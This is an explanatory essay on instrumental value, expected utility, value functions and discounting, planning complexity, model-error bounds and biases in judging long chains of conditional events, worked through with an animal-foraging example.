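# Instrumental reasoning about distant consequences and the proximate measures that replace it

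## Distant consequences, expected utility and proximate measures

To reason instrumentally is to value an act or a state of affairs for what it makes more or less likely later. When people save for retirement or squirrels bury nuts, the benefit depends on several uncertain later events. The theory of how to choose in such cases comes mostly from decision theory and economics. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns from numerical rewards, uses much the same mathematics.

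Following a long chain of events takes more knowledge and computation than real agents have. A common substitute is a proximate measure, or proxy, which can be observed soon after the act and tends to go with the distant goal. Examples are a pupil's test score and the sweetness of a fruit. Long-range utility is the value of the eventual outcomes by the standard of the person or process whose goal is at stake. That person or process is often not the agent. An employer sets a bonus for a salesman, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot, and natural selection, by analogy, leaves animals with tastes. A designer, in this broad sense, is whatever sets an agent's rewards to serve the designer's own goal.

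### Instrumental value

Decision theorists measure the worth of an act by its expected utility. Take every outcome the act might lead to, multiply the utility of each by its probability given the act, and add up the products:

EU(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O), summing over the outcomes O

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky (2007) applies the expected utility formula to the choice facing someone whose sister has pneumonia. Her survival has utility 1 and her death 0. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. Penicillin has no value in itself here and matters only because it makes her more likely to survive. A sibling who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would throw it away without caring any less about her.

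The instrumental value of an act is therefore the expected utility conditional on it, and choice depends on how far this exceeds the expected utility of the alternatives (by 0.6 for the penicillin). The instrumental value of a state likewise depends on comparing expected utility given the state with expected utility without it.

The bare expected utility formula relates acts directly to outcomes. As Yudkowsky points out, intermediate states come in only when the planner represents how events lead to other events, and then only as a convenience. Suppose a planner wants chocolate from the supermarket and needs the car keys to get there. If having the keys leads to the supermarket no matter how the planner got them, it is useful to look for the keys first and ignore the chocolate for a moment. The keys lose their value if the supermarket has no chocolate.

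A longer chain makes the convenience plainer. In Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) an animal eats sugary food in autumn, stores the calories as fat, survives the winter on the fat, mates in spring and has offspring in summer. The probabilities here are invented. An animal that eats stores fat with probability 0.9, and one that does not eat stays lean. A fat animal survives the winter with probability 0.8, a lean one with probability 0.5. A survivor mates with probability 0.6 and then has 2 offspring on average. A decision tree sets this out with the choice at the root and the chance events branching away from it:

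```
AUTUMN CHOICE
├── eat
│   ├── stores fat (0.9)
│   │   ├── survives winter (0.8)
│   │   │   ├── mates (0.6) ............ 2 offspring
│   │   │   └── does not mate (0.4) .... 0
│   │   └── dies (0.2) ................. 0
│   └── stays lean (0.1)
│       ├── survives winter (0.5)
│       │   ├── mates (0.6) ............ 2 offspring
│       │   └── does not mate (0.4) .... 0
│       └── dies (0.5) ................. 0
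└── do not eat
    └── stays lean (1.0)
        ├── survives winter (0.5)
        │   ├── mates (0.6) ............ 2 offspring
        │   └── does not mate (0.4) .... 0
        └── dies (0.5) ................. 0
```

### Solving the tree backwards

The value of eating depends on everything that follows it, so we calculate it by backward induction, starting from the final outcome. An animal that has mated expects 2 offspring. An animal alive in spring has a 0.6 chance of mating, so being alive in spring is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 expected offspring. The chance of surviving winter is 0.8 for a fat animal and 0.5 for a lean one, so entering winter fat is worth 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 and entering it lean is worth 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.60. An animal that eats has a 0.9 chance of entering winter fat and a 0.1 chance of entering it lean, so eating is worth 0.9 × 0.96 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.924. Not eating is worth 0.60,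 so the animal should eat, by a margin of 0.324 expected offspring.

The intermediate values are worth storing. Fat has an instrumental value of 0.36 (0.96 less 0.60), and eating produces fat nine times in ten, so eating has nine-tenths of that value. These values hold only while winters stay the same. If a run of mild winters raised the survival of lean animals to 0.8, neither fat nor eating would add anything. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term, because a planner must sometimes discard a stored value and recalculate it.

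This tree contains only one choice. When further choices follow, backward induction requires predicting what the agent will actually do at each one, which may differ from what the agent would now like to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of Ulysses, who would most like to sail past the sirens unbound, hear them sing and go home. A naïve chooser sets out unbound because that plan has the best outcome. A sophisticated chooser starts from the later choice and foresees that he will want to stay on the island once he hears the song, so he rules out sailing unbound and orders the crew to tie him to the mast.

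### Value functions and the Bellman equation

Backward induction assigns a number to every state, and a rule that does this is called a value function. The textbook treatment is *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In a Markov decision process, an agent picks an act, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the previous state and the act. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. This depends on how the agent will behave, so the most useful value function is the one for the best possible behaviour.

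Values defined this way obey the Bellman equation. In words, a state is worth whatever its best act can expect to bring: the next reward, plus the worth of the state that comes next. In symbols:

v(s) = max over acts a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × [ r + γ × v(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, s′ a possible next state, r the reward on the way there, and p the probability of getting that state and that reward after act a. The sum is over all possible next states and rewards. The factor γ weights later rewards. When γ is 1, the equation with the autumn numbers reproduces the calculation above, one step at a time.

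A state's value can easily differ from its reward. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent wanders at random over a five-by-five grid and loses a point whenever it bumps into the edge. Leaving one square earns a reward of 10, and leaving another earns 5. With γ at 0.9, the first square has a value of 8.8, less than its reward, because the agent is sent from there to a spot near the edge where collisions are likely. The second has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its reward, because it leads somewhere better.

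An agent with the right value function needs to look only one step ahead. It can compare the states it could reach next and choose the act that leads to the best combination of reward and value. This is optimal over the whole future because the values already include future rewards. If the agent stores values for acts as well as states, such as 0.924 for eating and 0.60 for not eating, it can choose the act with the larger value without looking ahead at all. The values are harder to obtain. Calculating them exactly requires accurate knowledge of the environment, enough computation, and a description of the present state that includes everything relevant about the past. Sutton and Barto believe these conditions are rarely met in practice, but agents can also estimate the values from experience.

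### Discounting and the effective horizon

In the Bellman equation, γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each further step of delay. A reward on the next step counts in full, one on the step after that is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

In the autumn example every payoff arrives on the fourth step (fat, winter, mating, offspring), so discounting multiplies the value of both options by γ³ and does not change their ranking. Discounting can change the choice when an option also has an earlier consequence. Suppose the effort and exposure of foraging do immediate harm equivalent to losing 0.1 offspring. The undiscounted gain of 0.324 is well above this. At γ = 0.9 the gain falls to about 0.236 and the animal still forages, but at γ = 0.5 it falls to about 0.04 and the animal does not.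 The choice switches at a discount factor of roughly 0.68.

Raising γ can switch an agent's choice from one option to another and then back again. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples in which an agent chooses between a left and a right branch. In the first, the agent goes left below γ = 0.5 and right above it. In the second, it goes left when γ is very small, right when γ is in the middle range, and left again when γ is very large. The choice can switch back like this when one branch holds both the quickest small reward and the biggest late one. Two agents with very different degrees of patience may therefore make the same choice.

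How far ahead does a discounting agent effectively look? A reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to

1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

so at γ = 0.9 the entire infinite future weighs as much as ten undiscounted steps, and at γ = 0.99 as much as a hundred. *POMRL* (2022) is among the works that use 1/(1−γ) as the definition of an effective planning horizon. It is a rule of thumb with a soft edge. At γ = 0.9 about 35 per cent of the total weight still lies beyond the tenth step. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter definition, the number of steps that takes in all but a fraction ε of the weight, which for this kind of discounting is log ε / log γ, rounded up. To capture 99 per cent of the weight at γ = 0.9 takes 44 steps. In the autumn example the switching point of 0.68 corresponds to an effective horizon of about three steps, though the offspring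 arrive on the fourth.

An agent that truncates its calculation at the third step and counts everything later as zero gives the offspring no weight, so no number of offspring would make foraging worthwhile to it.

An engineer may choose a discount factor, such as γ = 0.99, for mathematical reasons without holding any view on how much the future matters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a γ below 1 keeps total reward finite in tasks without an end and guarantees that standard solution methods converge.

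### Three sources of myopia

An agent is myopic when it acts as if later consequences did not count, but the literatures use the word for different conditions. For Sutton and Barto, a myopic agent has a discount factor of γ = 0, so it gives later rewards no weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the word to the naïve chooser, who cares where he ends up but ignores what he knows about his own later choices. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022) uses it for poor foresight in an agent who may be perfectly patient. An agent may also act myopically because it gets no reward for the consequence in question, even if it cares about its rewards at every delay and foresees everything. For example, a salesman on a quarterly bonus may see that he is annoying next year's customers.

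Gabaix and Laibson show how closely poor foresight can mimic impatience. Their agent does not discount at all. It estimates the worth of a future event by imagining it, each imagining is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the delay. A sensible agent does not take a noisy estimate at face value. It pulls the estimate towards what such events are usually worth, and pulls harder the noisier the estimate. If such events are usually worth about nothing, the average estimate comes out as the true value multiplied by

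D(t) = 1 / (1 + αt)

where t is the delay and α is the noise added per period, relative to how much such events vary. This is a discount function in all but name, and it has the hyperbolic shape, steep at first and then flatter, that psychologists often find in human choices.

Three animals each encounter the autumn food, where foraging has a cost of 0.1 and the offspring come three steps later. The first foresees the whole chain but has a discount factor of 0.63, which reduces the gain of 0.324 to a quarter, about 0.08. The second is perfectly patient but has noisy foresight with α = 1, so D(3) is also a quarter and its estimate of the gain averages 0.08. Both figures are below the cost, so the first animal leaves the food and the second does so on average. The third is patient and foresees accurately, but it also leaves, because the only reward it ever gets is the unpleasantness of foraging.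 The three animals therefore can't be told apart from this one choice.

In experiments too, a short planning horizon can hide a difference in what agents are built to pursue. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an artificial agent that values information as well as reward with one that plans for reward alone. At the shorter horizon (discount factor γ = 0.9), the two behaved identically on a simulated diagnosis task and on a bandit task (a choice among options with unknown payoffs). At the longer horizon (γ = 0.99), the information-valuing agent had a higher success rate, by 7 percentage points on the diagnosis task and 22 on the bandit task.

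One can separate the sources by changing the agent's circumstances. Better information should change the behaviour of a poor forecaster but not of an indifferent agent, while a new reward for the neglected consequence should change the behaviour of an agent that had not been rewarded for it. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden on monkeys that comes close to such a test. In an abstract task on a computer screen, the monkeys acted as if they discounted rewards by 10 per cent per second. If this were their true preference, a reward a minute away would be worth about a fifth of one per cent of an immediate one, and it would be hard to explain why they ever travel for food. In a foraging task with the same timing, also on a screen, the same monkeys showed very little discounting. Failure to understand the abstract task can explain both results, whereas a fixed rate of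 impatience cannot.

A request for restraint is evidence of discounting rather than noisy foresight. Ulysses asks to be tied to the mast because he foresees his own change of heart, whereas an agent whose only trouble is noisy foresight has no reason to ask. But a discounter who does not foresee his own weakness will not ask either, so the absence of a request is consistent with both explanations.

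### Meeting the standard without calculating

Expected utility theory specifies which acts a rational agent chooses, given the agent's beliefs and desires, but not the process that produces those choices. Schwarz makes this point in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, in reply to the common objection that nobody could work through a decision tree before every act. Someone walking to the shop for soap could at any moment turn round, break into a run or hum the national anthem, but the theory doesn't require them to consider these options.

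Schwarz goes further and treats calculating as an option alongside turning left and turning right. If calculating takes time or effort, then taking the better turn is better than stopping to calculate which turn that is. Strictly, the argument holds only for an ideal agent, who already knows the answer; a real driver at an unfamiliar junction may do well to stop and look at the map. But it still shows that rationality doesn't always require the calculation. Habits, settled plans and even a liking for following orders can all lead agents to the option they would have chosen by calculating, with less time and effort. They don't guarantee that result, and whether a given habit meets the standard depends on the world in which the agent uses it.

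The autumn animal can meet the standard in three ways. It can look ahead, working through fat, winter and mating as in the tree. It can consult a stored value, remembering that going into winter fat is worth 0.96 and going in lean 0.60, without thinking about mating. Or it can follow a rewarded proxy, the good taste of fatty food. If the taste has a strength of 0.324, the animal makes the same choice it would make using the full calculation, without knowing that winter is coming. If foraging carries no penalty, any positive strength is enough for choosing between eating and not eating. The exact strength matters when eating has to be weighed against something else, such as a foraging penalty of 0.1 or an hour of nest-building worth 0.2, because then the taste has to be in proportion.

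These methods can be combined. A chess program searches some moves ahead, then estimates the value of the position instead of searching the rest of the game. Hammond's *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) treats human decisions similarly. It truncates the decision tree and replaces each missing branch with a personal evaluation.

A stored value and a taste may carry the same number, but for the animal only the stored value is an estimate of something else. If winters turn mild, an animal that keeps track of outcomes can find out that 0.96 against 0.60 is wrong and revise it. A taste is what the animal is after, and the animal can go on satisfying it in full while the link to offspring weakens. The animal is then making a mistake only by the standard of its designer, natural selection. Yudkowsky's *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* makes this point in remarking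 that organisms carry out adaptations and do not pursue fitness. Engineers who design artificial agents can choose where to put their knowledge, and Sutton and Barto advise them to keep it out of the reward, which should specify only what the designer wants. Knowledge about how to get it belongs in the agent's initial values, where experience can correct it.

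## What it costs to calculate through many conditional events

The autumn tree has one choice and a few chance events, so it is small enough to solve on paper. In longer problems, the number of possible futures can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and small errors in the probabilities can grow into large errors in the answer. A faster computer can work through more futures, but it can't correct a wrong probability.

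### Counting paths and counting states

Suppose an agent can choose among three acts at every step, and each act has two possible outcomes. There are 3 × 2 = 6 possible paths one step ahead, 36 two steps ahead, and 6^10, or about 60 million, ten steps ahead. A machine that checks a million paths a second would check them all in about a minute. The same machine would need about 116 years for twenty steps.

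Suppose the world has only 100 distinct states. The 60 million paths must then pass through the same states repeatedly, and what can happen after a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. With backward induction, the agent therefore has to value each state only once for each number of steps remaining. Each valuation covers three acts with two outcomes each, so one step takes 100 × 6 = 600 evaluations and ten steps take 6,000. Computer scientists call this method dynamic programming.

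| Steps ahead | Paths in the tree | Evaluations with 100 shared states |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,776 | 3,000 |
| 10 | about 60 million | 6,000 |
| 20 | about 3.7 million billion | 12,000 |

The autumn calculation already used this simplification. Fat and lean animals that survive the winter have the same prospects in spring, so the calculation used a single figure of 1.2 expected offspring for both.

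This reduction in calculation requires each state to include everything that matters for the future. If fat animals also had better chances of mating, "alive in spring" would have to be split into "alive and fat" and "alive and lean". If every detail of the past mattered, every path would end in a different state, and no two paths could share the calculation of what follows.

A world with many features also has too many states to list. Twenty yes-or-no facts make about a million combinations, and forty make about a trillion. The computation in dynamic programming still grows linearly with the number of steps, but with forty facts each step involves about a trillion valuations.

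Hidden facts cause a subtler difficulty. Suppose the animal can't observe whether the coming winter will be mild and has to judge from the weather so far. Two animals in the same place with the same fat may have good reason to act differently if they have seen different weather. The agent has to plan from its beliefs about the hidden facts, which depend on its whole history of acts and observations. With three acts and two possible observations per step, there are again 6^10 histories after ten steps.

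### What complexity theory proves

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, classified these problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem's description. If the agent always sees the current state, the work grows only polynomially, whether the number of steps is fixed or infinite, so doubling the description roughly multiplies the work by a fixed factor. The problems are "complete for P", meaning they are as hard as any that a computer can solve in polynomial time, so splitting the work among many processors most likely won't make it fast. Splitting the work does make it fast when every act has only one possible outcome.

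When states are only partially observed, the finite problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe, but have not proved, that such problems take more than polynomial time.

The favorable result for fully observed problems also requires a description that lists every state. An engineer would rather write down the twenty yes-or-no facts and the rules by which they change. For very compact descriptions of this kind, *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that the optimal policy (a rule that assigns an act to each situation) is provably not computable in polynomial time. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani and colleagues showed in 1999 that if states are hidden and the process has no fixed end,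 no algorithm can always determine whether a good enough policy exists.

An agent that considers only simple policies can still face hard calculations. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* examines partially observed problems in which the policy has to be short enough to write down. Finding the best small policy is complete for the class NP^PP, so it is probably easier than the unrestricted problem but still out of reach of polynomial methods. Even calculating the exact expected reward of one given small policy is hard (complete for PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE). The long-range utility of a rule can therefore be hard to calculate even when the rule is very easy to follow.

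These are all worst-case results. They rule out a method that is fast on every problem of the given kind, but a particular problem may be faster to solve if it has few reachable states or if its hidden facts hardly affect the choice.

### Sampling a few of the futures

An agent can give up exactness and look at only a random sample of futures. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) analysed such a planner in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*. The planner uses a simulator that takes a state and an act and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. It tries each of its k acts C times from the present state, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of H steps. It counts any reward beyond that depth as zero. Working back up, it averages the C results for each act at each state and keeps the highest average.

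The computation required grows as (k × C)^H, regardless of the number of states, which may even be infinite. The planner needs only the average value of the next states, and a modest sample can estimate this well even if it misses almost all of them. Similarly, a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one, because the accuracy of an average depends on the size of the sample and the spread of the answers.

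However, the number of simulated transitions grows exponentially with the horizon. With three acts and ten samples of each, looking five steps ahead takes about 24 million simulated transitions, and looking ten steps ahead takes about 590 trillion. The exact tree for ten steps, where each act had only two outcomes, has far fewer paths, about 60 million. Sampling is worthwhile when an act has thousands of possible outcomes, or infinitely many.

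The guarantee, however, requires a very large number of samples. With three acts, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.9, the greatest possible value is 10. To guarantee a loss of no more than 1, the paper's formulas require a depth of 79 steps and about 56 billion samples of each act at every node. The size of the resulting tree is a number with nearly 900 digits. Nobody could run the planner at these settings, so the theorem matters for what it proves about the number of states.

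Kearns and colleagues describe some ways to reduce the computation. Because of discounting, distant estimates have less effect on the present choice, so the planner can take fewer samples deeper in the tree. One such scheme reduces the running time to its square root, which is much faster but still exponential. The planner can also merge nodes at the same depth that represent the same state. If only N states are reachable, the tree has at most N nodes at each depth and about N × H in total. As before, sharing states reduces the work, but here the planner doesn't have to list them in advance.

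In general, though, the exponential growth is unavoidable for a planner that has only a simulator. The proof uses a tree that splits in two at every junction, with a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing along the branches indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to search a number of leaves proportional to 2^H, where H is the number of steps. A ten-step tree has about a thousand leaves, and a thirty-step tree has about a billion.

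If each junction had a reliable signpost, the planner could follow the signs and reach the reward in H steps. Much of the appeal of proximate measures is that they can act as signposts, but they shorten the search only as long as they point toward the reward.

Another way to avoid this calculation is to choose among a limited set of strategies instead of working out the best act for every possible future. Kearns, Mansour and Ng show in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories* that a finite amount of simulated experience can be enough to pick a near-best strategy from such a set, even for infinitely large problems with hidden states. If one strategy can be gradually adjusted into another, the time for each round of improvement grows only linearly with the horizon. But the chosen strategy is only near-best within the set, and every strategy in the set may be poor.

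### Small errors in a long product

If ten events all have to happen, and each has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, their joint probability is 0.9^10, or 0.35. If each probability is actually 0.95, the joint probability is 0.60, and if each is 0.85, it is 0.20. An uncertainty of 0.05 either way in each probability therefore produces a threefold range in the joint probability.

An error of this size can easily reverse a decision. Suppose the chain leads to a benefit of 100 and the alternative is a certain 40. At 0.9 per link, the chain is worth 35, so the agent should take the 40. At 0.95 per link, it is worth 60, so the agent should pursue the distant benefit.

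The range is this wide because all ten errors are in the same direction. If each link's estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or too low, independently of the others, the errors partly cancel, and the joint probability lies between 0.27 and 0.43 about nine times in ten. But errors in real plans often have a common cause. An enthusiastic planner may be too hopeful about every link, or one outdated belief about winters may distort several estimates.

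When two options depend on the same uncertain event, an error in its estimated probability multiplies the value of both by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. An animal choosing between two foods that are equally hard to get doesn't need to know its chance of mating in spring, provided that neither food affects that chance. It needs accurate estimates only for the events whose probabilities differ between the options. When a distant benefit competes with an immediate one, an error about any event leading to the distant benefit can change the choice.

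### Errors in a learned model

A planner that learns about its world from experience has some error in all its transition probabilities. The simulation lemma is the usual way to work out how far these errors distort the values it calculates. Lecture slides by Jamieson for a University of Washington course state the lemma as an exact equation, in which the error in an act's value is the discounted sum, over all later steps, of the error that the wrong probabilities cause at each step.

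Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states, and let R be the largest possible reward, with the smallest being zero. At any one step the mistake can cost at most ε times the greatest possible value, which is R/(1−γ). Adding this up over the effective horizon of about 1/(1−γ) steps gives the standard bound:

error in value ≤ γ × ε × R / (1−γ)²

The bound therefore grows with the square of the horizon. If a model misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at each step and rewards are at most 1, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 0.9, where the greatest possible value is 10. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 99 and the greatest possible value is 100, so the bound is almost useless to the planner.

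Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that bounds of this kind are too pessimistic at large discount factors because they account poorly for how probability errors compound. A simple argument gives a tighter bound. If the real and modelled courses of events run side by side with an error of 1 per cent, they diverge with a probability of at most 1 per cent per step, and once they have diverged, later errors can't make them diverge again. Counting only the first divergence gives a bound of about 50 instead of 99, which still allows an error of half the scale from a model that is 99 per cent right at every step.

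### When a shorter horizon gives better choices

If calculations about distant consequences are unreliable, it may help to leave them out. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) investigated this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* by separating two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is part of the goal and determines how well the agent has done. The agent uses the planning discount factor in its calculations and is free to lower it. The planner in their study estimates a model from data and acts as if the model were true.

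They prove a bound on how much such a planner loses compared with the best possible behaviour. With rewards between 0 and 1, one can write it in terms of the true effective horizon T and the planning horizon H:

loss ≤ (T − H) + 2 × H² × e

The term T − H is the price of ignoring the later future, and it shrinks as H rises. The other term is the price of trusting an inaccurate model, and it grows at least with the square of H. The quantity e measures sampling error and falls as the data increase, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. (It also rises somewhat with H, which the following figures ignore.)

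Suppose the true horizon is 100 steps and e is 0.01. The bound is 200 when the agent plans over all 100 steps and reaches its minimum of 87.5 when it plans over 25. With four times as much data, e falls to 0.005 and the best planning horizon doubles to 50 steps. No agent can lose more than 100 here, so a bound of 200 is uninformative and even 87.5 is weak. The useful result is that the bound is lowest at an intermediate horizon, which lengthens as the data improve.

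Jiang and colleagues explain why a shorter horizon can protect against bad data by comparing the problem to overfitting in statistics, where a very flexible curve fits the noise in a small sample. With two acts and ten states, there are 1,024 possible policies. A planner that considers only the next reward will pick the same policy whatever the transition probabilities are, assuming no ties, so errors in those probabilities don't affect its choice. As the planning discount factor rises, more policies become optimal under some set of transition probabilities, and near 1 there are at least 256. Errors in the data can therefore lead a patient planner to many more wrong policies.

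The experiments support this. The researchers generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two acts, all with a true discount factor of 0.99. For each problem they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random behaviour, and planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The best planning discount factor rose with the amount of data in almost all the problems, but its average stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. A discount factor of 0.65 gives an effective horizon of about three steps, compared with a true horizon of a hundred.

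These random problems probably favour short horizons. Every act in every state brings some reward, and each act can lead to any of five of the ten states, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps and little is lost by ignoring what comes later. In the autumn problem, however, an animal that stopped calculating after three steps because its data on winters were poor would miss the whole benefit of foraging. The right horizon therefore depends on how accurate the model is as well as on how far away the consequences are.

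Limited computation has a similar effect even when the model is perfect. Jiang and colleagues gave a tree-sampling planner called UCT an accurate simulator of a standard test problem whose episodes last hundreds of steps. They allowed it 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated runs before each action and varied the planning depth up to 20 steps. An intermediate depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. A fixed number of runs covers a deep tree more thinly than a shallow one, so a planner with too few runs predicts the future inaccurately.

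One way for an agent to find the right horizon is to hold back part of the data, plan from the rest with several discount factors, and test each plan on the held-back part. In the random problems this came close to the best fixed discount factor at every data size, whereas fixed factors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 each did badly at some sizes. An agent can also vary its horizon from state to state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and looks further ahead where the error is small. It learned good behaviour more efficiently than model-based agents without this adjustment and agents with no model.

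### When people judge the chain as a whole

People rarely multiply probabilities, and their intuitive estimates of long chains tend to be too high. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a combination of several such events. Their choices suggested that they judged the probability of the combination to be closer to the probability of its components than it was. They therefore overestimated the chance that all the events in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

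For example, someone with this bias may prefer a bet that seven successive events will all happen, at a probability of 0.9 each, to a bet on a coin toss. The probability of all seven is only 0.48, but 0.9 sounds high. The same person may prefer the coin toss to a bet that at least one of seven unlikely events will happen, at 0.1 each, although that has a probability of 0.52. Both mistakes make a long plan seem safer than it is, because the planner overrates the chance that every step will succeed and underrates the chance that at least one of many small things will go wrong.

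Practice with the separate events doesn't seem to remove this bias. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) found that with more experience of the component events, people's estimates for combinations tracked the true values more closely but remained too high. *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions* (Beyth-Marom, 1981) varied whether the events were repeated or unique and whether they were causally linked, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. It would therefore be rash to assume that the bias is as large for a career plan or a military campaign as it is for bets on repeated events.

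### When people judge the chain link by link

Yudkowsky has warned that the obvious remedy, estimating the probability of each link and multiplying, can produce the opposite error, which he calls the multiple stage fallacy. Someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and ends up with an overall probability that is far too low. One of his examples is the statistician Nate Silver's six-stage forecast of Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination, which Trump won.

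Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the three mistakes that Yudkowsky thinks are usually involved in the fallacy. One is to multiply the probabilities that the stages have at the outset, when each should be conditional on success at all the earlier ones. For example, a candidate might be equally likely to be strong or weak, where a strong candidate passes each of six stages with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. At the outset, the candidate has a 50 per cent chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6 per cent. But a candidate who has passed the first stage is probably strong, and so has an 82 per cent chance of passing the second. The true chance of passing all six is about 27 per cent.

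The forecaster can't observe the candidate's strength, just as the animal couldn't observe the coming winter, but each stage the candidate passes is evidence about it. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on earlier successes don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprising success changes their minds less than seeing one would.

Another mistake is to overlook alternative routes. In the autumn example, the probability that eating leads to fat, survival and mating is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. An animal that eats and stays lean may also survive and mate, which adds 0.03 to the total probability of mating. The addition is small because one route accounts for most of the total, but it would be large if there were a dozen other ways to get through the winter.

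The remaining mistake comes from people's reluctance to give extreme probabilities. If ten stages each have a true probability of 0.99, the probability that all ten happen is about 0.90. A cautious forecaster who puts each stage at 0.9 arrives at 0.35. Adding more stages lowers the total further, so a sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough of them. The same reluctance can also make an event look too likely, as *Disjunctive Arguments Can Be a Reverse Multiple-Stage Fallacy* points out. If an event could come about in ten independent ways, each with a true probability of 0.01, its overall probability is about 0.10. Someone who puts each at 0.1 will arrive at 0.65.

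Yudkowsky had also criticised Kaufman's own estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional, that he knows of only one plausible route to revival, and that he had wanted the answer to be favourable. He accepts that it is hard to imagine earlier successes vividly enough. He also admits that the many "other" categories in his first version together gave a 75 per cent chance of failure, which he later corrected.

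His more general defence is that splitting a large question into steps makes people think about each step, and that businesses do this routinely. A firm that wants to know how many visitors to its website will buy something estimates the share that passes each stage and multiplies. Kaufman says this works much better than guessing the total, though he cites no figures. This case is favourable because the firm can find the conditional probabilities by counting how many of the visitors who reached one stage went on to the next, without having to imagine anything. Forecasters of cryonics or an unusual election have no such counts to use.

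People's reluctance to give extreme probabilities could contribute to both overestimation and underestimation. It raises a low total when someone guesses the probability of a whole ten-link chain at once. When someone estimates each link separately, it lowers the high probabilities, and multiplying them compounds the error. Overestimation is therefore the main danger when the links have known frequencies and a person guesses the total instead of multiplying, which is the right correction. If a person has to guess the probabilities of many links, the main danger is underestimation when the true probabilities are high, the links share a hidden cause, or there are alternative routes around them. Estimating each link's probability given the earlier events, and using fewer links, will then help more than careful arithmetic.

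Forecasters can also test their estimates without outside data by dividing the same chain of events into fewer stages and estimating it again. Ten stages at a probability of 0.9 each are equivalent to five longer stages at 0.81, so both estimates should give roughly the same overall probability. If that probability rises sharply with fewer stages, the forecast depends on how the forecaster divided the chain.

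## When consequences beyond the horizon can be ignored

A limited agent can look only so far ahead, and the consequences it ignores could change its choice. Ignoring them does no harm when the act that looks best over the steps it examines is also best over all steps. Sometimes discounting guarantees this by giving later consequences too little weight to change the choice. Otherwise the agent relies on an assumption about the world, such as that the effects of its acts fade with time, or that the effects it can't foresee are as likely to favour one act as another.

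### A bound on the later steps

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the first H rewards and counts everything after that as zero. The first reward it leaves out has a weight of γ^H. If that reward and all the later ones were 1, together they would be worth

γ^H × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ^H / (1 − γ)

The steps after the first H add between zero and γ^H / (1 − γ) to an act's value. So if one act leads another by more than γ^H / (1 − γ) over the first H steps, it is better overall, whatever happens afterwards. If its lead is smaller, it may still be better, but the agent has no proof of it.

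If an agent looks 100 steps ahead with γ = 0.9, everything after that is worth at most about 0.0003 out of a maximum total of 10, so an act that is ahead by almost any margin at that point will stay ahead. With γ = 0.99, the later steps can be worth up to about 37 out of 100, so an act that is ahead by 30 after 100 steps can still turn out worse.

| Discount factor | Greatest possible total | Most that can come after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 500 steps |
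|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.5 | 0.0003 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90 | 37 | 0.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 990 | 905 | 606 |

To be sure that a lead of 0.1 will hold at γ = 0.99, the agent has to look 688 steps ahead.

Without discounting, there is no such guarantee. Suppose one act gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another gives nothing for the first H steps and 1 on every later step. An agent that looks H steps ahead chooses the first act. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the second act's rewards can always start just beyond it.

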